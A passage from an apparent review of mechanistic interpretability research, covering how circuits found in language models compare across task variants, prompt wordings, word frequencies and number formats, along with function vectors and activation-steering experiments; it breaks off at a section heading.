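If examples of one task can rely on different mechanisms, a circuit found on all of them should presumably explain none of them well. Rai and colleagues tested this with an extreme case, a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for each task explained the other task poorly. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. But the circuit found on the mixture reached 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit.

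This follows from how the search and the test work. The search averages each connection's score over all the examples and keeps the connections with the highest averages. In a made-up example, a connection that scores 1 on addition and 0 on entity binding averages 0.5, so it ranks above one that scores 0.1 on both. The search therefore keeps important connections from each task. The test runs the circuit on one prompt at a time. On an addition prompt, the addition connections are all present, and the entity-binding connections seem to do little harm. Faithfulness drops when a circuit lacks something the model needs, but the test does not penalize a circuit for including a second mechanism.

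The connections in the mixed circuit fit this explanation. Of these, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. Just 2% were in neither.

One remedy is to sort the examples before searching for circuits. Rai and colleagues grouped examples by which connections scored highly on each, without using labels for the task or variant, and then searched for a circuit in each group. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. Sorting worked less well within a task. In the seven pairs of variants with no transfer in either direction, the groups mostly separated the variants, but the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in only four pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, sorting did not consistently beat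 random groups, and the researchers treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

### Families of prompts within IOI

The original IOI dataset mixes 15 sentence frames and two name orders. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. They start from the heads that directly affect the answer. For each head, they look for a small set of signals from earlier components that the head needed to attend where it did, then trace those components in the same way. The method needs only one run of the model and no contrast prompt. They applied it to 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of frame and name order, and kept those the model answered correctly.

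How the circuits grouped depended on the model. In GPT-2 small, they split mainly by whether Mary comes before or after John in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped by wording, and name order hardly mattered. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, they showed only a weak tendency to group by either.

In GPT-2 small, one of the Name Mover Heads appears in both families and copies the right name in both, but the signals that direct its attention are very different and point in partly opposite directions. When Mary comes second, four heads mark her with a signal that the researchers describe as indicating the second item in a parallel pair, and an S-Inhibition Head writes a matching signal at the end of the sentence. When Mary comes first, this marking would pick out John, and the model instead relies on more general signals about parallel structure.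 A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that fitted better than chance in a statistical test. The finding that the inputs differ is therefore better supported than the account of what they mean. That finding also agrees with earlier evidence that GPT-2 small solves IOI mainly by tracking positions.

Franco and colleagues compared two representative circuits in Pythia-160M, one for sentences about people "working at" a place and one for sentences about people "commuting to" it. The two wordings belong to different families, but most of the heads matched one to one and served the same function with different words. The model seems to route information in much the same way for both wordings, although the circuits were distinct enough to sort the prompts by wording.

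### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether differences between circuits are meaningful. It uses a single task, for which the required computation should stay the same, and varies only how often the words occur in the model's training data. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and it has to output the target. The researchers sorted words into four frequency bands with matching word lengths, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they ran three circuit searches, each with a fresh sample of words, which gave 75 circuits in total.

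Most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, while two searches within the same band had an overlap of 0.39. Only 15% of all the connections found in that model appeared under every condition, which would suggest specialised circuits if searches within a band agreed more closely.

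The researchers then tested whether the connections found in only one band help that band more than the others. They added the connections unique to one band to the core that all conditions share, and measured the change in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the band the connections came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 1 point. Connections specific to rare words should have helped much more with rare words than with common ones.

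The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on any circuit. They replaced the model's activity at the last token with its activity on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model then output the other prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better than swaps between bands.

A search that finds no difference between circuits is convincing only if it can detect a difference when there is one. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Under one cue the model had to copy from the prompt, and under the other it had to look up the answer in a table it had memorised. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table lookup on MLP layers. The search found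 different circuits for the two rules. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the connections unique to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This control shows that the method can detect a large difference, but it might miss a small one. The researchers estimate that the smallest advantage they could reliably detect was about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model. They also kept or removed each connection at all positions at once, so the test would not detect two bands using the same connection at different positions. Frequency did have one clear effect, which was that the prediction settled 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common words. The evidence suggests that rare and common words still take the same route through the model.

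A smaller replication, in which models chose "is" or "are" to match a subject, gave similar results. Connections unique to one band helped the other bands 94–99% as much as they helped their own. However, one of the five models showed a statistically reliable advantage of about 2 percentage points for the original band.

### Why overlap is a poor guide

The table sets the overlap of connections from these studies next to what happened when the researchers tested the circuits.

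| Circuits compared | Overlap | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in Pythia-1.4b, different word frequencies | 0.37 | No reliable difference in function |
| Copying in Pythia-1.4b, same frequency, new words | 0.39 | Each works on the other's prompts |
| Copying and a memorised table, small transformers | 0.21 | No transfer |
| Variants of four tasks, transfer both ways (median) | 0.54 | Each works on the other's prompts |
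| Variants of four tasks, transfer one way (median) | 0.55 | One works on the other's prompts |
| Variants of four tasks, transfer neither way (median) | 0.45 | Neither works on the other's prompts |
| IOI, original and with Mary three times | 0.85 | Original circuit scores 2.6 times the model's logit difference |

No overlap threshold separates circuits that perform the same function from those that don't. The copying circuits overlap less than the pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, and the highest overlap occurs in a case where the old circuit badly misrepresents the model.

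The numbers are hard to compare partly because chance overlap depends on circuit size. If two circuits each contain a randomly chosen share $p$ of the model's connections, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$. This gives 0.03 for circuits with 5% of the connections and 0.18 for circuits with 30%.

Redundancy is probably the more important problem. If either of two connections can carry the same information, a search that removes connections one at a time can remove either one and keep the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that small differences between samples are enough to change which one is kept. The circuits found from two samples then differ even though the model contains both connections and processes the prompts in the same way.

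The circuit found for a task also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two search methods on six tasks in five models. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks. Differences between circuits from two papers may therefore reflect the papers' methods more than the models.

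How consistent a model looks across prompts depends on the circuit's units as well. Li and Subramani also extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task and measured how much of each circuit consisted of components that recur in at least half of the examples. With attention heads and whole MLP layers as the units, the median was 89% under one method and 78% under the other. With individual MLP neurons, it was about 4% under both. A whole MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two prompts can share the layer and still use different neurons within it.

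Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that even the rule for breaking ties can matter. They compared the ten top-scoring attention heads in two versions of a model that predicts steps in short proofs. The two lists overlapped heavily when they used a fixed rule to choose among heads with equal scores, but far less when they chose at random.

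Many automatic searches also add up a connection's scores over all token positions. A connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can then score near zero, while one with small effects everywhere can rank near the top. Haklay and colleagues measured this cancellation on IOI in GPT-2 small. Allowing opposite effects to cancel changed 17% of the top 1% of connections, while switching between subsets of the data changed 4%. Changing the wording often moves the important words to other positions, so it could change the summed scores even if the mechanism stayed the same.

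### Which changes alter the computation

Running circuits on each other's prompts is a better test than overlap, but the results can be hard to interpret. If both directions fail, the mechanisms are probably different. A one-way failure is less clear. In the copying study, Pythia-1.4b circuits from the two rarer bands had 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands had only 72% on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were simply larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. Other tests found no separate mechanism for rare words, although the one-way failure alone would suggest one.

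Rai and colleagues made all their circuits the same size, so this exact explanation doesn't apply to their 86 one-way pairs, but a related one might. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for three. The model could be using a different method for three numbers, or more of the same method. Rai and colleagues allow that one mechanism may include the other. So the seven pairs that failed in both directions are much better evidence of separate mechanisms than the 86 that failed in only one.

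The results of transfer tests also depend on how strictly the researcher isolates the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, the accuracy of the shared copying core rose by 85 percentage points when all the outputs of every component in the circuit were kept, rather than only the selected connections. Almost any circuit might seem to transfer when so much of the model is left intact.

With these cautions, the results are fairly consistent. Replacing words with rarer or more common ones, while keeping the prompt's pattern, seems to change mainly what the search returns. So does removing the ten words between the two copies of the sequence, which Bayat Makou and colleagues tried in Pythia-160M. The circuits with and without these words had an overlap of 0.54, but each worked nearly as well on the other's prompts. Changes to where the answer is or what competes with it are more likely to alter the computation.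 Asking for the eighth object instead of the first alters it in Qwen2.5-7B, and reversing the names seems to alter it in GPT-2 small. A second mention of Mary is an intermediate case, since the same heads receive extra information that weakens the answer.

This is a tendency across a handful of tasks, so a researcher can't rely on it to classify a new prompt. Replacing "drink" with "kiss" keeps the structure of an IOI sentence but may bring in parts of the model outside the circuit. The effect of a change also depends on the model. Reversing the names divides the prompts into two families in GPT-2 small but hardly affects the grouping in Pythia-160M.

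Repeating the search at least shows how much variation to expect when nothing important has changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches on fresh samples, keeping only the connections that most of them find. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this kind of voting into a mathematical guarantee. They run the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep a component only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If each subset leaves out an example with probability $p$, the result is guaranteed, with high confidence, to survive any

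$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.9$, $r$ is 4. On IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones at the same or higher accuracy. Four replacements are a small change to a dataset of several hundred prompts, though, and rewording the task replaces all of them.

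## Comparing circuits and moving computations between tasks

Some critics say that a circuit explains only the task it came from. In replying to them, Merullo and colleagues describe the most pessimistic case, in which a language model solves every task in its own way and researchers could describe a circuit for each without getting any closer to understanding the model. Researchers have tested the objection by comparing the circuits for two tasks, or by taking activity that a model produces during one task, inserting it during another, and checking whether it has the effect they expected.

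### One circuit for two tasks

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. The prompt starts with a solved example, which shows that the answer should be a colour. It then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black bowl and a yellow ball, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does badly at this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. They first repeated the IOI analysis on this model and found the same types of heads as in GPT-2 small.

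They then applied path patching to both tasks. The model seems to handle each of them in three stages.

| Stage | IOI (answer: "Mary") | Colored Objects (answer: "blue") |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "John" occurred before | The same types of heads detect that "pencil" occurred before |
| Signal to the last token | Inhibition heads signal where *not* to look | Content gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
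| Copy | Mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it | Mover heads attend to the colour words and copy the one they attend to most |

To check the role of the content gatherer heads, the researchers stopped them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, about what the model would get by guessing among three colours. Doing this to random heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

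The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium also has a "negative mover" head, which attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of that name, the wrong answer. This head affects the logit difference more than any other. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding heads lower the score of the correct name, so the circuit did not replicate exactly.

To measure the overlap between the two circuits, Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads at each stage. This gave 32 heads across the two tasks, and 25 of them (78%) appeared in both circuits. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover appeared only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers appeared only in the Colored Objects circuit. The 78% figure depends on the 2% threshold, and the researchers say the field has no well-defined rule for which components belong in a circuit.

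The two tasks are also more alike than they look, since both use templated prompts and require the model to copy one item from a short list. Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects because they already knew it well and had noticed that it needed a similar strategy. The result is good evidence that GPT-2 Medium has a reusable routine for choosing from a list, but we can infer little from it about how often two arbitrary tasks share a circuit.

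### Redirecting four heads

GPT-2 Medium gets only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right, although it always names one of the three colours in the question. The inhibition heads could help rule out the wrong colours. They are active on this task, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. Replacing their output with activations from another prompt improves the logit difference by 1–3%.

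Merullo and colleagues therefore tested making these heads behave as they do in IOI. At the last token, they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they redirected only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they redirected only the negative mover.

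This is not a practical way to improve a model, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose what the heads should attend to. The negative mover's share of the gain is unsurprising, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to and the researchers pointed it at the wrong answers.

The inhibition heads are more informative because they should work mainly by changing what the mover heads do. They had this effect here, as they do in IOI. The movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The explanation of IOI correctly predicted the effect of an intervention in another task, which is much stronger evidence than the number of heads the tasks share.

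It is less clear why the model doesn't use the inhibition heads this way on its own. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object matters arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information may be incomplete when the inhibition heads run.

### How much overlap to expect

The circuit for the greater-than task, where the answer is a later year, is mostly different. Merullo and colleagues say that in GPT-2 small it has essentially no heads or behaviours in common with the IOI circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, they found 18 components for greater-than, of which three also contribute to IOI and four to Colored Objects. The shared components are mostly induction heads. MLP layers do most of the number comparison, and the circuits for the other two tasks do not include these layers.

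The reported overlap between the greater-than and IOI circuits is 3 out of 18 components, or 17%, but the denominator includes only the greater-than components. Counting the components in either circuit, as in the 78% figure, would give 3 out of 44, or about 7%.

Naming a country's capital falls in between. Four of the 16 components in that circuit also appear in the circuits for the other two tasks, and all four are mover heads. Early MLP layers build up information about "France" at that token, and the mover heads then use it to promote "Paris". The model seems to reuse the same final step, fetching an answer from an earlier token, even though the answer isn't in the prompt.

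Overlap between IOI and Colored Objects also shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five are the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL act as movers on both tasks, and one acts as a negative mover on both. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so it may use different heads to carry out the same steps on two tasks.

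High overlap can also be misleading. Li and Subramani argue that two circuits may share a component simply because the model needs it for everything. They tested this on addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of school science questions. If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should reduce performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

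For circuits made up of attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing another task's. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with the other. For circuits made up of individual MLP neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP layers. A shared MLP layer is therefore very weak evidence of a shared algorithm, because almost any two tasks will share some MLP layers.

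This criticism applies less to the 78% figure, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads for IOI and Colored Objects, and their comparison with greater-than shows that overlap in GPT-2 Medium can be low. Addition was also an exception in Li and Subramani's results. Removing the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit it was compared with reduced accuracy by 95% on addition, against 25% on the other tasks.

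### Shared heads with different jobs

A head that matters in two tasks may do different things in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this by changing the question but not the information in the prompt. Each prompt states whether there are direct links from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One question is whether the links from A to B and from B to C are both present, and another is whether the link from A to C is present.

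In five models, the researchers chose three attention heads and a later point in the residual stream. They changed one head's output by a fixed amount and measured the response downstream. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, a small open model, changing the question more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. Its influence on the second went from −0.0145 to almost zero.

They then changed the task without changing the prompt. The question in the prompt was whether the link in fact 1 was present. They took the model's average activity on questions about fact 2, subtracted its average activity on questions about fact 1, and added the difference in an early layer. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered as if the question were about fact 2. Across edits in both directions, each model switched its answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. Random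 changes had no such effect.

The later heads also switched. In the last of the three heads, the share of the response that depended on fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen. A researcher who had studied only questions about fact 1 might have called this a head for reading fact 1, which would have been wrong for questions about fact 2. One could also say that the head always does one thing, which is to pass on whichever fact the question is about. Whether a shared head "does the same thing" depends partly on how abstractly the researcher describes it.

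Many heads besides the two that Mohapatra and Bassett tested individually also seem to contribute to the shift in the answer. Restoring either of those two to its original output while leaving the early change in place recovered less than 2% of the shift.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a similar contrast. When the same task is prompted in two styles, 73% of the heads that the study associates with the task are the same, and these heads produce the same outputs in both styles. When two different tasks share a head, its outputs often differ between the tasks.

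### Similar tasks, different routes

Merullo and colleagues found two tasks that look different but that language models solve with similar mechanisms. Models can also use different mechanisms for tasks that look alike. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied tasks with the same formal structure, in which two steps combine to give an answer of the form $g(f(x))$. For example, to get from a film to its director's year of birth, $f$ gives the director and $g$ gives the year.

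The researchers checked whether the intermediate answer $f(x)$ appears inside the model before the final answer. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into scores for words, as if that layer were the last. They mainly studied a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, and used only examples where the model got both the separate steps and the combined task right.

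When the task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers. When the task involved films, the director's name never showed up, even though the model gave the right year. The trace of the intermediate number differed even between two arithmetic tasks that were identical except that the model had to add 10 in one and 100 in the other before doubling.

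The logit lens can miss a word that the model has computed, because the information may be in a form that the method can't read. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore also moved activity between tasks. They copied the model's activity while it was finding the German opposite of one word, at the point where the intermediate answer was clearest. They then inserted this activity while the model was finding the Spanish opposite of another word. This made the Spanish opposite of the *first* word more likely. That word was not the answer to either prompt, so the inserted activity must have carried the intermediate answer, which the model then translated into Spanish. The effects were smaller in examples where the logit lens had found no intermediate answer.

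The route the model took was related to how it represents words. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the representation of the input gets close to the representation of the final answer. The better this worked on a task, the fewer signs the model showed of computing an intermediate step ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks). Perhaps the model learns to go from input to answer in a single step on these tasks during training, and combines steps only when it can't do this. Accuracy was only weakly related to the route ($r^2 = 0.22$).

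A shared formula is therefore a poor reason to expect two tasks to share a mechanism. The antonym and film tasks both involve two-step questions, but they work differently, so tracing the first would not have shown how the second works.

### Function vectors

Khandelwal and Pavlick moved an intermediate answer from one task to another. Researchers can also try to move an operation, such as "give the opposite", without any particular word attached. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Adding this representation, the function vector, to the model's activity makes the model carry out the task on new inputs. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, describe a version of the procedure:

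1. Write prompts that demonstrate the task with a few examples, such as hot → cold and big → small, and end with a new word, such as "clean".
2. Write a second set in which the examples no longer follow the rule, such as house → cold and eagle → small.
3. For each attention head, average its output over the good prompts and insert this average while the model reads a spoiled prompt. Measure how much the probability of the right answer ("dirty") rises.
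4. Select the set $S$ of heads with the largest average effect, and add up their average outputs $\bar a_h$ at the last token:

$$v = \sum_{h \in S} \bar a_h$$

Researchers choose how many heads to use, and *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used 100 for each of its Llama models. To apply the vector, they add it to the residual stream at some layer while the model reads another prompt.

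Todd and colleagues report that function vectors work in prompts without examples and in natural text, both unlike the prompts the vectors came from. Adding two vectors also triggers a combination of their tasks, to some extent. These results suggest but do not prove that the vector for "opposite" represents the idea of an opposite, regardless of the prompt.

Opiełka and colleagues tested this with seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals. They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended English examples, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning that their cosine similarity was close to zero. For comparison, the researchers built "concept vectors" from a different set of heads, whose outputs were similar for the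 same relation across formats.

In Llama 3.1 70B, they then added each kind of vector for "opposite" to a prompt with mixed examples, where the model tended to translate "salty" into French. The table shows which token's probability rose the most, and by how many percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
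| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from the multiple-choice prompts mostly encoded the tendency to start an answer with a bracket. Across relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent but usually weaker.

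The two kinds of vector come from almost entirely different heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads for each kind did not overlap. So the heads that encode the relation most consistently differ from those that do most to make the model apply it. A vector can be very effective on one type of templated prompt and still depend on the template.

### Moving operations between reasoning problems

Giving the opposite of a word takes one step, whereas a model working through a hard problem may write thousands of tokens. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, adapted function vectors to this setting. They mainly studied Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of it trained further for reasoning, on four kinds of problem:

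- route planning, in which the model looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities (the travelling salesperson problem)
- 3-SAT, in which it decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together
- graph navigation, in which it finds a path between two points in a network
- problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition

The researchers recorded the activity in layer 17 at every token of the models' written reasoning. For each kind of problem, they sorted the tokens into 50 clusters with similar activity and labelled the clusters based on the surrounding text. One cluster tended to appear when the model chose the nearest unvisited city, another when it was about to add up distances. For each cluster they wanted to test, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over its tokens to get a vector for the candidate operation. They had selected these heads,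 about 2% of the total, using simple tasks such as antonyms and capitals.

If the labels are right, adding a vector should make the model perform the labelled operation more. Lippl and colleagues gave Phi-4 a route-planning problem and some random routes, then added each vector as the model continued. The table shows the change from the model's normal behaviour.

| What they measured | Best layer and strength | Same layer and strength for all | Best result minus the effect at the output | Vector rebuilt from likely words |
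|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routes that always go to the nearest city | +56% | +1% | +33% | +21% |
| Number of different routes | +144% | +58% | +74% | +62% |
| Tokens before the first distance calculation | −87% | −86% | −45% | −72% |
| Tokens before the final answer | −82% | −61% | −64% | −16% |
| Words about verifying | +707% | −26% | +516% | +72% |
| Words about comparing | +1,104% | +31% | +1,060% | +2,459% |

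The large effects in the first column of results shouldn't be read as typical, because each is the maximum across several layers and strengths. With one setting for all vectors, the effects on distance calculations and final answers largely persisted, but the preference for the nearest city almost vanished, and the model used fewer words about verifying than normal. Some tuning is reasonable, since Lippl and colleagues note that the nearest-city vector works better in a slightly earlier layer.

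The last two columns show two controls for whether a vector simply makes certain words more likely. In the first, the researchers added the vector right before the output, where it can raise the scores of words but can't affect any further computation. After they subtracted the largest effect they could get this way, a substantial effect remained on every measure. In the second, they built a new vector that favours the same 100 words as the original. It was weaker than the original on five of the six measures, but more than twice as strong on words about comparing, so the original's effect on that measure may come mostly from the words it favours.

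A vector can also trigger one step of an algorithm while preventing the model from carrying out the rest. At the setting that brought distance calculations forward the most, the model stopped producing new valid routes. The vectors for comparing and verifying, at their own best settings, nearly stopped it from producing any.

To test transfer between problems, the researchers took four vectors from AIME solutions and added them during route planning. The vectors were labeled solving equations, verification, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning. All four significantly increased the number of different routes and the share that went to the nearest city. The effects on that share were 2.8% to 6.2%, compared with 56% for the tuned route-planning vector.

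Vectors for operations from mathematics problems can therefore influence route planning, but it is less clear that the operations themselves transferred. It is not obvious why a vector for solving equations would make a model visit the nearest city. Trying more routes and preferring the nearest city are both typical of the reasoning version of Phi-4, so all four vectors may push the model towards a more thorough style of reasoning. Vectors of the same size with unrelated labels would be a useful comparison.

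Another of their experiments gives better evidence that a specific operation can transfer. Lippl and colleagues used very simple prompts to extract one vector for naming the first point on a path and another for naming the last. They added these to Phi-4 partway through a route-planning solution, just after it had written a route. Each vector made the model mention the corresponding city significantly more often, but not the other city, a pattern that a general change in style would not produce.

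Combining operations was less reliable. One task required the model to find the endpoints of two paths and choose the one with the higher reward. In Llama-3-8B, adding together the vectors for these two steps worked nearly as well as giving the model solved examples. This also worked in some Phi and Qwen models but not others.

### Whether the model uses the operation on its own

If adding a vector triggers an operation, the later layers can respond to that vector, but the model may not produce it when it performs the operation without intervention. For example, GPT-2 Medium can use its inhibition heads to answer most Colored Objects questions once researchers redirect those heads, but when it runs normally, its correct answers come from other components.

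AlgoTrace provides some evidence that the model normally uses the mechanisms it identifies, because its vectors come from activity that occurs while the model is reasoning. Lippl and colleagues also clustered route-planning and AIME solutions together and found many clusters that appear in both, though some of these could reflect shared notation. In the route-planning solutions alone, 8 of the 46 clusters they examined fitted a linguistic pattern, such as punctuation, better than a step in an algorithm.

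To test whether a model normally uses a vector, removing the vector is more direct than adding it. When the researchers subtracted the distance vector during route planning, the model became less likely to calculate a distance. This suggests that the model relies on something along that direction, but subtraction can also push the activity there to values that never occur in normal use. Setting that activity to its usual average would disturb the model less. Showing that mathematics and route planning share an operation would require the same removal to disrupt that operation in both tasks and leave the rest of the reasoning intact.

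## The same problem in symbols, words and code

Anyone who can work out 36 + 47 can usually work out thirty-six plus forty-seven, or how many marbles two children have together if one has 36 and the other has 47. The sum is the same each time, so arithmetic is a good way to test whether a model also uses a circuit found on bare symbols when the problem is written in a more natural form.

To answer any of these prompts, a model roughly has to work out which operation the problem calls for, move the numbers to the position where it will predict the answer, and calculate. The first step is almost trivial with bare symbols, since the plus sign marks the operation. A circuit could therefore transfer at one stage and fail at another, and a single score for the whole circuit wouldn't show which stage failed.

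### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 - 68 =", mainly in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations.

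The researchers then examined single neurons. One neuron in layer 24 activates strongly when the prompt is a subtraction with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the right answer, 158, but also the scores of wrong answers such as 157 and 170. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number or a result with a certain remainder. Many of these neurons raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules of thumb are independent and apply in no particular order.

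About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour, and 91% of these fitted at least one type of rule that the researchers had defined. To test the rules, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell more on prompts the rule covers than on others. On covered prompts, it fell by an average of only 29 percentage points from about 95%, presumably because neurons of other types still supported the right answer. When they instead switched off neurons chosen for each prompt from all the rules that apply to it, accuracy fell much further.

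The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than prompts it got right, although these neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. Kantamneni and Tegmark offer a rival account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three models represent numbers as a kind of helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. The two accounts could be compatible, since a neuron that responds to remainders might be responding to a position on such a helix.

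It is also risky to assume that one circuit handles all sums written in digits. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) compared additions with one to eight digits per number in Gemma-2-2b. Different attention heads mattered when the two numbers had the same length, when one had a single digit, and when neither was true. This may partly be an effect of position, because Gemma splits numbers into digits and longer numbers shift everything after them. Whatever the cause, a circuit found on short sums may not carry over to long ones, even in the same format.

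### From digits to number words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. For each format, they used attribution patching to find the 1% of MLP neurons at the last position that do most to make the model answer "44 + 22" differently from "44 − 22". They scored the model's own answers rather than the right ones, because a method based on right answers would describe a circuit the model rarely uses in formats where it mostly fails.

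| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Since the circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.145 means that they share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would have an overlap of only about 0.005.

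The correlations across models are based on only 13 points, and better models may simply have both more overlap and higher accuracy. The comparison within each model is more convincing. To measure how much a model relied on the digit circuit for each problem in words, the researchers added up the attribution scores of the circuit's neurons. Problems with higher totals were more often correct. In English, this correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models, and the median across models was 0.38. The researchers also used real activation patching in place of the approximation, and found that patching the circuit's neurons had more effect on problems that the model solved. This pattern was much weaker for random neurons.

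When a model hardly used the digit circuit, its answer was almost always wrong, but when it did use the circuit, it could still fail for other reasons. Failure is also easier to predict than success here because it is so common. In Italian, the median model got 93% of problems wrong, so predicting failure every time would be right that often. But a high failure rate can't explain why accuracy was close to zero on English problems with low totals, since the median model solved more than a third of all English problems.

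The circuit doesn't seem to have to come from digit problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, when the samples had equal accuracy, circuits found on any of the four formats predicted success on the other three. A circuit found only on digit problems that the model got wrong predicted almost nothing. For practical use, the model's uncertainty about its next token is a simple alternative to the circuit measure. It explained about as much of the variation in success in English and considerably more in Spanish and Italian.

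Low use of the digit circuit has at least two possible explanations. The model may calculate differently when it reads words, or it may still have the digit circuit available but fail to pass it usable numbers. De Varda and colleagues measured only which neurons matter at the last position, and say they can't infer what those neurons compute.

### When circuits for words and digits are interchangeable

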